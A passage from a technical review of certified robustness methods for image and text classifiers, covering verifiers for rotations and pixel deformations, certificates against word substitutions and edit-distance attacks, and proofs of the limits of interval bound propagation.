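The training loss resembles the one in IBP training for l∞ balls. For each image, Yang and colleagues pick a random angle from the full range and combine the ordinary loss on the image rotated by that angle with the IBP loss on a narrow piece of the range around that angle. Computing the loss over all the pieces would take far too long, so only the final check covers every piece. Patch training likewise uses only a few random positions and leaves full coverage to the final check.

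Ordinary certified training also helps. Balunović and colleagues combined DiffAI, a provable training method for l∞ balls, with random shifts. For shifts of two pixels on MNIST, pixel intervals then certified 42% of images instead of none, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.1% to 98.0%. The loss of accuracy was much larger on CIFAR-10. For rotations of ±2°, pixel intervals certified 77.8% of the images that a large DiffAI-trained network classified correctly, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 40.2%. For a PGD-trained network with 83.8% accuracy, intervals certified 1.3% and DeepG certified 91.1%.

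Yang and colleagues also applied their certified training to a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. The certificate is a range of outputs that holds for every rotation of the photograph by up to 2°. With ordinary training, the range was 180° wide, which is too wide to be informative. With certified training, it was 5.43° wide on average. The typical error on unaltered images was 5.36° with certified training, lower than the 6.07° from ordinary training but higher than the 4.85° from adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting.

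### How many pieces each method needs

DeepG originally ran on CPUs and was slow, so Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rebuilt it for GPUs as Super-DeepG. They prove that the best line under the samples must touch at least one of them. The program can therefore use a formula to compute the best slope through each sample and keep the best result, for all pixels at once and without a linear programme. It also replaces the repeated subdivision in the second step with a fixed grid of angles. For rotations of ±30° on MNIST, split into 1° pieces, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40, with the same certified accuracy of 98%. Part of this speedup comes from the change of hardware.

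They then compared it with FGV on the networks that Yang and colleagues had trained, choosing each tool's piece width so that both tools certified about the same share of images.

| Attack | Certified accuracy | FGV: pieces | FGV: seconds per image | Super-DeepG: pieces | Super-DeepG: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 94% | 240 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 63% | 100,000 | 1.04 | 1,600 | 0.97 |
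| Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 13% | 10,000 | 0.79 | 125 | 1.28 |

Intervals need between 8 and 80 times as many pieces, but each piece takes so little computation that the total times on the two harder datasets are similar. The CIFAR-10 pieces are 0.0002° wide. Within one piece, the source of a pixel 16 pixels from the centre moves by less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel. Even beside a sharp horizontal edge, the pixel's value changes by about 0.014 of one brightness step. This is far smaller than the l∞ radii of 2 or 8 steps that certified training usually targets, which probably explains how the network keeps its high accuracy on unaltered images.

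When the network has had no special training, the linear bounds are clearly better. For rotations of ±10° on the CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG paper, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images with pieces of 1°, taking 1.9 seconds per image. FGV certified 6% with pieces of 0.002°, 19% with pieces of 0.0002°, and 23% with pieces of 0.00002°. Reducing the pieces to 0.000002° still certified only 23% and took 443 seconds per image.

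Cohen and colleagues report this plateau without explaining it. It is unexpected because, in exact arithmetic, the intervals shrink to a single image as the pieces shrink, so FGV should eventually certify every image that Super-DeepG has proved robust. Rounding is one possible cause. Across the narrowest pieces, the source of a pixel near the edge of the image moves by less than a millionth of a pixel, and single-precision numbers the size of its coordinates are about a millionth apart. If rounding is the cause, the limit comes from the implementation, but it still applies in practice.

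Super-DeepG also certified 18% of 100 Tiny ImageNet images against rotations of ±5°, on a network with no geometric training. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory.

### Tighter bounds instead of more pieces

Splitting becomes harder when the attacker has several parameters, because the pieces multiply, and ten pieces for each of four parameters make 10,000. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to avoid splitting by bounding the curve with several lines on each side.

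Suppose the point that a pixel samples from the original image moves across a white line one pixel wide. The pixel's value rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Any straight upper bound must reach the peak or pass above it, and any straight lower bound must stay at or below 0, so one line on each side encloses as much area as the interval [0, 1]. Two upper lines, one along each side of the peak, follow it exactly and halve the area. The enclosed region is still convex, so a standard verifier can handle it.

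Batten and colleagues used two lines per side and Venus, a verifier based on an exact solver. They tested each method on 50 MNIST images with a limit of 30 minutes per image. On a convolutional network with rotations of ±10° and no splitting, the share of certified images rose from 20% with single lines to 48% with two. The gain was at most six percentage points on a small fully connected network, because that network was so fragile that only very small transformations were worth testing. The curves are almost straight over such small ranges, so a second line adds little.

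The advantage also shrinks once the range is split. For a combination of rotation and shear on CIFAR-10 with four pieces, DeepG had certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. Venus certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with double lines, so most of the improvement came from the verifier.

Batten and colleagues object to splitting because every piece requires another call to a slow verifier. This objection is weaker when the verifier is fast. For rotations of ±30° on MNIST with pieces of 6°, the double lines certified 91% of images in 28.3 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With pieces of 1°, Super-DeepG certified all 98 images that the network classifies correctly, in 0.40 seconds each. Splitting therefore seems the better choice for a single parameter. The choice is less clear for many parameters, where nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly.

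### Adding noise to the angle

Randomised smoothing can also take advantage of the small number of parameters. The defender transforms the image by many random amounts and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions, so the noise is on one or two parameters instead of 784 pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced the first certificates of this kind for geometric transformations.

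The proof is simplest when two transformations in a row are equivalent to one. If an attacker brightens an image and the defender then adds a random brightness change, the two changes combine into one, so the usual argument about shifted noise applies. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) calls such transformations resolvable. Rotations are not resolvable, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, and interpolating twice blurs the image more than interpolating once. Li and colleagues therefore sample the attacker's angles and bound how much the error can vary between samples. This gives a bound on the interpolation error, which they include in the certificate.

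Their method reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of ±30°, the first non-trivial result at that scale. As with other smoothing methods, the guarantee holds with high probability and applies to the smoothed classifier's majority vote. The deterministic verifiers above have not scaled to classification datasets larger than Tiny ImageNet.

Interpolation also breaks a symmetry that norm balls have. If an attacked image lies within ε of the original, the original lies within ε of the attacked image, so a certificate computed for either one covers the other. But rotating an image and then rotating it back gives a blurred copy of the original. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* points out that proving robustness around the received image therefore does not show that the original would have the same label. A certificate for the clean image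 is still valid, but a deployed system may never receive it.

### Shifting every pixel separately

Many distortions, such as those from a bent page or an uneven lens, can't be described by a single rotation angle. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can separately shift the point from which each pixel takes its value. In their main experiments, no point may move by more than δ pixels horizontally or vertically.

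For a greyscale image, this threat set is exactly a box, because each pixel can take any interpolated value within the allowed displacement of its original position, independently of the other pixels. IBP can therefore start from pixel intervals without loss of precision, as it does for the l∞ ball.

The intervals are easy to compute. In the square between four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value at (v, w) has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw. This is linear along any horizontal or vertical line, so its extremes over a rectangle lie at the corners. For δ = 0.5, the reachable square overlaps four of these squares in four smaller rectangles, which have nine distinct corners in total, so the verifier only has to evaluate nine points.

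The displacement limit applies to each pixel separately, so no shared constraint is lost in the box, as the transport budget of a Wasserstein ball is. The limit also means that each pixel's new value depends only on nearby pixels. For δ = 0.5, a black pixel five pixels from the nearest stroke stays black, and a white pixel at a straight edge stays at least half bright. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the black pixel's interval is [0, 1] and the white pixel can fall to 0.

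The intervals are useful only for small displacements. At δ = 1, any white pixel beside a black one can take the black pixel's value, so the attacker can erase a digit whose strokes are at most two pixels wide. Unlike a small Wasserstein ball, the threat set then contains the all-black image, so no method could certify two such digits from different classes. On an MNIST network trained with DiffAI, an exact solver with a limit of five minutes per image certified 91% of images at δ = 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.9.

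In a colour image, the three values of a pixel share one displacement, so the box is no longer exact. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 random deformations of CIFAR-10 images and found that the sampled values covered 98.84% of their intervals. The individual intervals are therefore tight, but this figure does not measure how much precision the box loses by treating the three colour values as independent.

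### Requiring neighbours to move together

Independent displacements can make an image look ragged even when δ is small. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness limit γ, which is the most that the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ in each direction. With γ = 0, every pixel must have the same displacement.

The smooth threat set is smaller than the box, but pixel intervals can't represent the smoothness condition because it applies to displacements. The verifier first bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of that pixel's displacement. A linear programme that includes the smoothness limits then maximises or minimises the verifier's bounds.

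The paper gives an example with two pixels, x0 and x1. The network is robust if x1 − x0 − 0.125 is positive. For δ = 0.5, the intervals are [0, 0.25] for x0 and [0.25, 0.75] for x1, which give a lower bound of −0.125. Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of x0 and x1. The linear bounds are x0 ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w, and together they give

x1 − x0 − 0.125 ≥ 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

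If v and w can vary independently between −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is still −0.125, so the linear bounds alone do not improve it. Requiring v and w to differ by at most 0.25 raises the minimum to 0.0625, and the certificate succeeds. Only this smoothness limit links the pixels here, whereas in a rotation they all depend on one angle.

The table shows the share of 100 MNIST images certified on a small convolutional network trained on PGD examples. The linear bounds come from DeepPoly.

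| Largest displacement δ | Any deformation, linear bounds | Any deformation, exact solver | γ = 0.01, linear bounds | γ = 0.01, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 89% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 76% | 32% | 88% |

Without a smoothness limit, the starting box is exact, so the gap between 6% and 89% at δ = 0.4 comes entirely from the bounds inside the network. Training a network of the same design with DiffAI nearly closes the gap, giving 74% and 76%. Ruoss and colleagues note that the higher rates for γ = 0.01 are partly due to a weaker attacker.

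Rotations are a special case of smooth deformations, but this method covers only very small ones. On an MNIST image, a rotation of about 2° moves the sources of the corner pixels by half a pixel in one direction, and one of 30° moves them by more than eight. For small angles, the obstacle is therefore the limit on displacement. Ruoss and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to a singularity at the centre of rotation that makes γ large. That explanation seems mistaken because the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by sin θ everywhere in the image, which is only 0.035 for 2°. For rotations, they recommend DeepG and similar methods.

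Smoothing has a similar difficulty when each pixel can move separately. *DeformRS* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to the displacement of every pixel and reports a certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius limits the Euclidean length of all the displacements combined. Shifting a whole MNIST image by 2 pixels moves each of its 784 pixels by 2, so the combined length is 2 × √784 = 56. (The paper's formula gives about 40, which appears to be too low.) The certificate therefore covers a shift of the whole image by at most 2/28, or about 0.07, of a pixel. The paper describes the deformations it can certify with this method as imperceptible.

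## Replacing and editing words

When an attacker can shift each pixel of a greyscale image separately, the threat set is a box, because changing one pixel doesn't restrict the changes to the others. Word replacements are independent in the same way. If an attacker may replace each word of a film review with one from a short list of near-synonyms, the choice at one position doesn't affect the lists at the others, so the threat set contains every combination. This set suits IBP better than an l2 ball does, even though it isn't a norm ball. Insertions and deletions break the independence because they move every later word to a new position.

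### One box per word

The network first looks up a vector for each word, usually with a few hundred coordinates. For each position, a verifier takes the vectors of all the words on that position's list and finds the smallest box that contains them. Together, these boxes form the bounding box of the threat set, and IBP can start from it.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for two tasks. In the first, the network decides whether a film review from the IMDB website is positive or negative. In the second, called SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each word's list contains up to eight close neighbours, and a language model filters out replacements that don't fit the context. The attacker may replace every word at once, so an IMDB review has a median of 10^31 possible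 versions and a maximum of 10^271.

Giving every word on a substitution list the same vector would make the network trivially robust, but the lists overlap. Linking every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, puts 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The table shows accuracy under a search-based attack and certified accuracy for both ordinary and IBP training. The bag-of-words models average or add up the word vectors, ignoring word order. The convolutional network combines short runs of words, and the LSTM processes the words in order. The attention model weights the words in one sentence by their relevance to the other.

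| Task and model | Ordinary: attacked | Ordinary: certified | IBP training: attacked | IBP training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

After IBP training, the convolutional network's certified accuracy is within a percentage point of its accuracy under attack, so the bounds are nearly tight. Accuracy was much lower after training on randomly altered reviews, at 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

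IBP training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. The models are also small. The LSTM and the attention model needed new interval rules because they multiply uncertain numbers together, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's long chain of computations makes the bounds even looser.

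### Points in the box that are no word

The box is exact between positions but loose within each one. A box around ten 300-dimensional word vectors has 2^300 corners, and IBP has to cover every corner even though at most ten of them are words.

Suppose the list for one position contains "film", "movie" and "picture", with the vectors (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Both coordinates run from 1 to 3, so the box has the corners (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), of which only (1, 3) is the vector of a word. The two-unit example network from the start has the output ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Over the box, x1 + x2 runs from 2 to 6, but its values for the three words are 4, 3 and 5, so its true range is [3, 5].

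| Method | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals from the box | [2, 6] | [−2, 2] | [0, 6] |
| Intervals from checking the list | [3, 5] | [−2, 1] | [2, 5] |
| True range | [3, 5] | [−2, 1] | [2, 4] |

If the review counts as positive whenever the output is above 1, checking the list proves that no replacement changes the answer, but using the box doesn't. The upper limit of 5 is still too high because IBP combines the first unit's value for "picture" with the second unit's value for "film".

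The same method works for a whole text. Let φ(v) be the vector of word v, L_i the list for position i, and w_i the weights that a first-layer unit applies to that position. The unit's largest pre-activation is

b + Σ_i max over v in L_i of w_i·φ(v),

where b is the unit's constant. The maxima add up because the attacker chooses each word independently. This is the support function of the threat set, and computing it takes one multiplication of vectors for each word on each list.

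Jia and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their networks first pass each word vector separately through a learned linear layer and a ReLU. The convolutional network reached the 74.2% in the table when they computed the boxes after this layer, in effect by checking the list for each of its units. When they put the boxes around the original vectors and ran IBP through the layer, they couldn't train a network to more than 52.2%. The second figure comes from a development set instead of the test set, but that is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. Computing the boxes after the layer also lets training rotate and shrink the word vectors until each list fits its box well.

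### Limiting the number of changed words

Suppose the attacker may change at most t words. As with pixels, the bounding box does not reflect this limit. The exact first-layer range comes from adding the t largest gains, where a position's gain is the most that any word on its list can raise the unit's value.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, started their intervals after the first layer because a box around the input would let every symbol change at once. They bounded the increase in each unit by t times the largest gain from one substitution, where t is the number of substitutions allowed. This is simpler than computing the exact bound, but looser. Suppose a unit takes in 200 words, one of which can raise it by 0.5 and the others by 0.1 each. With t = 3, the largest possible increase is 0.5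 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Their method gives 1.5, and ignoring the limit on substitutions gives 20.4.

The experiments used shallow convolutional networks on single sentences from film reviews. The attacker could replace up to three characters, each with one from a neighbouring key on the keyboard. This threat set is finite, so the true robust accuracy could be found by running the network on every sentence the attacker could produce, up to 1.4 million for one original.

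| Training | Unaltered sentences | Under attack | Every sentence checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training appeared to work as well as IBP training until the full check found errors that the attack had missed, including one on the altered text "you've sern them a million times". For synonyms, which give the attacker far fewer options, accuracy under the full check was 74.6% with adversarial training and 76.5% with IBP. IBP also takes the same amount of computation however many changes the attacker may make.

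Using word vectors that place synonyms close together raised the share of sentences that IBP could certify by up to 33.2 percentage points, even when the network was trained normally.

### What an insertion or deletion does to the box

Deleting the first word of "the film was good" moves "film" to the first position, "was" to the second and "good" to the third. It also shortens the text, but IBP needs a fixed number of coordinates. Adding a blank at the end keeps the length constant, but the boxes remain very loose.

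After one deletion in a 200-word review, each position holds either its own word or the next one. The attacker can produce at most 200 shortened reviews, but the bounding box allows 2^200 combinations, about 10^60, most of which skip or repeat words throughout the text. If the attacker can instead insert any word anywhere, the box has to cover the whole vocabulary at every position, so it contains every text of that length, just as the box for changing any one pixel contains every image.

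Certificates for edits therefore have to start from something other than a box per position.

### Following the edits through a recurrent network

An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each word. If the attacker deletes a word, the LSTM skips one update. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses this to apply IBP to edits that change the length of a text.

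The user describes the attacker with a set of rules and limits how often each one applies. For example, the attacker may delete "to" or "the" once, and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" once. These rules produce nine texts from "to the movie".

The verifier reads the original text from left to right and groups the possible states by the rules the attacker has used so far. After "to the", the group with no deletions contains one state, and the group with one deletion contains two, one from reading only "to" and one from reading only "the". The verifier draws a box around each group's states, then uses interval arithmetic to process the next original word and its replacements. The word "movie" can be third in one group and second in the other because the verifier tracks each group's place in the text separately.

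The number of LSTM steps grows only in proportion to the length of the text, although the number of possible texts may grow exponentially. But merging states loses precision, as it generally does with boxes. Merging a state in [1, 2] with one in [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes values that neither contained, and the verifier may have to merge states after every word.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni also train networks on these bounds and report high certified accuracy. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) introduced the rule language and used it to train convolutional networks, but gave no certificates. The method works best with narrow rules. A rule that inserts any word is possible in principle, but the verifier would have to put a box around the whole vocabulary at that step.

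### A Lipschitz bound for edits

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derive such a bound for the edit distance. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, a text with margin g is safe against g/G edits, rounded down. Their method, LipsLev, needs only one run of the network per text.

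The analysis covers convolutional networks that add up the outputs of the last convolution over all positions in the text. In a single convolutional layer with a filter q characters wide, a replaced character affects at most q filter positions and is multiplied by a different weight in each. The total change is therefore at most the largest distance between two character vectors times the sum of the sizes of the q weights. This argument is sound for replacements.

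For insertions, the published formula appears to be wrong, because an inserted character also shifts its neighbours within the filter. Take a filter with ten weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and two characters with the values ½ and −½. The formula allows a change of 10 × 1 = 10 per edit. Suppose the two characters alternate throughout a long text, except for one missing character in the middle. The nine filter positions that span the gap contribute 10 to the total after the ReLU. After the attacker inserts the missing character, the ten positions that contain it contribute 25, so a single insertion changes the total by 15.

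A bound that accounts for the shift would count the first weight once, the second twice and so on. That gives 55 in this example instead of 10, so the certified distances would shrink accordingly.

For each dataset, the table shows the published results for the version of the network on which LipsLev certified the most texts at distance 1. AG-News contains news items to sort by topic, SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and the Fake-News figures cover only 50 texts. "Every edit checked" is the true robust accuracy at distance 1.

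| Dataset | Unaltered | Every edit checked | IBP, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

The full check found at least as many robust texts as LipsLev certified, so the LipsLev figures at distance 1 are lower bounds on the share of robust texts, whether or not the proof is correct. Nobody ran this check at distance 2 because there are too many texts to check.

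The IBP column shows the drawback of starting the intervals very late. The verifier ran the network as far as the sum over positions on every edited text, up to 85,686 for one AG-News item, before computing any intervals. On AG-News this took 31.5 seconds per text, slightly longer than the 29.1 seconds for checking every edit exactly. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds.

All these networks have a single convolutional layer, and adapting them to the Lipschitz bound lowered their accuracy. On SST-2, an ordinarily trained network of this kind reached 86% to 89% accuracy on held-out sentences, compared with 63% to 67% with LipsLev training and 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

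### Deleting most of the input at random

Randomised smoothing can use deletion as its noise. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each symbol of the input independently with probability p, classifies many of the shortened copies and takes a vote. Although the noise consists only of deletions, the certificate also covers insertions and replacements.

Suppose the attacker replaces r symbols. With probability p^r, the noise deletes all r of them, and the remaining copy is one that the original input could have produced with the same deletions. Let μ be the winning class's vote share on the original. At most 1 − μ of all copies get another answer, so even if all of those are among the copies without the r symbols, the winner keeps a share of at least

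μ − 1 + p^r.

The answer is safe if the vote share minus (1 − p^r) is at least one half. For p = 0.995 and r = 128, p^r is about 0.526, so the certificate requires a vote share of at least 97.4%.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues applied this to MalConv, a network that detects malicious programs from their raw bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, it classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. With on the order of a thousand runs per file, its certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128 bytes was 91%.

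The median certified distance was 137 bytes. Even a unanimous vote can't give more than 138 at this deletion rate, so the rate limits the certificate far more than the network's uncertainty does. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

The guarantee also depends on the type of edit. With a vote share of 99% and p = 0.995, the formulas in *RS-Del* guarantee that the answer won't change under up to 134 replacements, 136 insertions or 780 deletions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which builds on the same group's edit-distance certificates, also identifies replacements as the worst case.

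Such extreme deletion works because program files are long. The median distance of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file size, which suggests that a typical file has around 250,000 bytes and that over a thousand remain after deletion. In a 20-word sentence, a deletion rate of 90% leaves two words on average, and even a unanimous vote then covers only six edits.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. Long texts lose a larger share of their tokens (words or pieces of words), so about the same number remain whatever the length. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the deletion rate.

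They tested the method on four tasks: two kinds of review, spam, and unreliable news. Compared with fixed deletion rates, the mean certified distance rose by more than 50% on average, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only about five extra edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred, each further edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more.

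### The language models within reach

*AdaptDel* uses RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer with more than a hundred million parameters, and runs it 4,000 times to certify one text. RoBERTa is by far the largest model used with the edit-distance certificates described here, but the guarantee applies only to the vote and holds only with high probability. The certificates that hold with certainty are still limited to much smaller networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still presents LipsLev, which uses convolutional classifiers, as the Lipschitz-based defence for text.

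Abad Rocamora and colleagues give two reasons their method doesn't extend to transformers. Most transformers take tokens instead of characters as input, so a single typo can change how the surrounding text splits into tokens. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant. For synonym replacement, where the positions stay fixed, they cite earlier work that verified transformers with intervals and related bounds.

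All these models are classifiers that choose from a few labels. In 2019, Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for models that produce text, such as translation systems, and none of the later certificates discussed here covers such a model. For chatbots, researchers haven't even agreed on a threat set for harmful prompts.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning. "I loved it" and "I hated it" differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier certified against any one-word replacement in either sentence must give both the same label. Huang, Marchant and colleagues make this point about word replacement, and *AdaptDel* calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. The synonym lists avoid most such cases, but only if the attacker keeps to the lists.

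## What the certificates cover and what they leave out

Image distances, like edit distance, only roughly match the changes that preserve meaning. A certificate covers every input in its threat set but proves nothing about inputs outside it, including those with changes that a person would barely notice.

### Moving a guarantee to another threat set

A certificate for the l∞ ball of radius 2/255 covers a whole Wasserstein ball only if an attacker limited to that Wasserstein ball can't change any pixel by more than 2/255, or about 0.008. For a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, normalised as a whole, this limits the Wasserstein radius to about 0.000005, a fortieth of the median radius that Levine and Feizi certified with noise on flows.

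A network may withstand attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. Wong and colleagues tested this on a small residual network trained to be certifiably robust to l∞ changes of up to 2/255. Their Wasserstein attack at radius 0.1 reduced this network's accuracy from 66% to 61% and an ordinary network's from 95% to 3%. That radius is 6,000 to 18,000 times the Wasserstein radius that the l∞ certificate covers, depending on how the colours are normalised, so the result is purely empirical.

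Some transfer is plausible. If the margin were a linear function with weights of equal magnitude on all 3,072 colour values, protection against l∞ changes of 2/255 would extend to a budget of at least 12, because the Wasserstein attacker can't use all the weights at once. That corresponds to a radius of 0.008 or 0.025, still well below 0.1.

The 61% also depends on an attack that later proved weak. Hu and colleagues did not run their stronger attack on the l∞ network, and nobody seems to have retested it, so 61% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

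On MNIST, a network trained to be certifiably robust to l∞ changes of up to 0.1 also withstood larger Wasserstein perturbations than a normally trained network. Turning every pixel fully black or white before classification barely helped against Wasserstein perturbations, although many researchers consider it an almost complete defense against small l∞ changes on MNIST.

Hu and colleagues tested whether training against Wasserstein attacks helps with the ordinary distortions that motivated the threat model. The table gives the accuracy of their own, better-trained networks. The blurs are 3 and 7 pixels wide.

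| Distortion | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Mild blur | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Strong blur | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

They conclude that the training helped only against blur on CIFAR-10, though their figures also show a gain for the 20° rotation on that dataset. In nearly every other case the trained network did worse than the ordinary one, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. The distortions are far larger than those the training protects against. A 20° rotation moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average Wasserstein distance of 2.8, while an attack at a radius of 0.1 or less was enough to reduce the trained network's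 accuracy to 52%.

### Three points that defeat intervals

A better description of the threat set removes the precision loss before the first ReLU, but not the loss after it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that some of the later loss is unavoidable, even for threat sets that intervals describe exactly (l∞ balls around single numbers).

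Their main result concerns three points: −2 and 2, which have a negative label, and 0, which has a positive one. The borders between the classes lie at −1 and 1. A network is completely robust if its output has the right sign at every distance below 1 from each point. This is easy to achieve, for example with

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. But no ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout, allows IBP to prove the property for every radius below 1.

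In the example, if x lies in [−r, r], each ReLU has the interval [0, r], so IBP gives the output the interval [1 − 2r, 1], although the true range is [1 − r, 1]. The proof for the middle point therefore fails from r = 0.5 onwards. IBP's lower bound is too low because it allows both ReLUs to equal r at once, which would require x to be both positive and negative.

With other weights, IBP can certify a larger radius. The function 1 − k·ReLU(x − c) − k·ReLU(−x − c), with k = 1/(1 − c), also changes sign at −1 and 1, and IBP can certify its midpoint up to a radius of (1 + c)/2, which is 0.9 for k = 5 and 0.99 for k = 50. The weights have to grow without limit as the radius approaches 1.

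The general proof starts from the borders, −1 and 1. A completely robust output is positive just inside them and negative just outside, so it must be 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues work through a network's operations one at a time to show that whenever a ReLU network gives two different inputs the same output, IBP can't exclude that output on some interval strictly between them. So the computed bounds contain 0 on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, and IBP can't prove that the output is positive there.

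Networks with one hidden layer have a more severe limit. Suppose the points lie two apart on a line with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points for any such network, where the brackets mean rounding up. This rules out certifying nine points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 points at 0.1, even though the threat sets are well separated. For any number of points, however, there is a one-hidden-layer network that is truly robust at every radius below 1.

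The output has to rise by 2 and fall by 2 in turn, so its slope must change by at least 2 between one gap and the next. Each change comes from a ReLU that switches on there and stays on to one end of the line. With k points, the absolute slopes of the active ReLUs add up to at least k − 2 at one of the two ends. The slopes largely cancel in the true output, but IBP adds their absolute values, so the interval at that end widens with every extra point.

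These limits also apply to other threat sets. For example, an image of two adjacent pixels with a total mass of 1 is determined by m, the mass of the first pixel. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε is then the interval from m − ε to m + ε, and every first-layer unit is a linear function of m. If the images with m = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have alternating labels, no ReLU network allows IBP to certify all three at every radius below 0.1, even if it starts from exact first-layer ranges.

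Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of the low certified accuracy on photographs, which seems too strong. The three-point theorem applies only when threat sets of different classes touch. Two CIFAR-10 images have touching l∞ balls at 8/255 only if none of their 3,072 values differ by more than 16 brightness steps, which would make them nearly the same picture. The one-hidden-layer theorem doesn't need the sets to touch, but practical networks have more layers. Earlier work they cite shows that networks with two hidden layers can approximate functions in a form that intervals can analyse. Certified accuracy on photographs may instead be low because such networks are too large or too hard to find by training, which the theorems do not address.

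The proofs also depend on the activation function. IBP would be exact for 1 − |x| if a single absolute-value unit replaced the two ReLUs. But in preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues, such activations did not make training or verification easier.

### Certified accuracy when the box is exact

Results for l∞ balls show what certified training can achieve when the starting box matches the threat model exactly. The table gives the highest certified accuracies in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues.

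| Dataset and l∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 40.06% |

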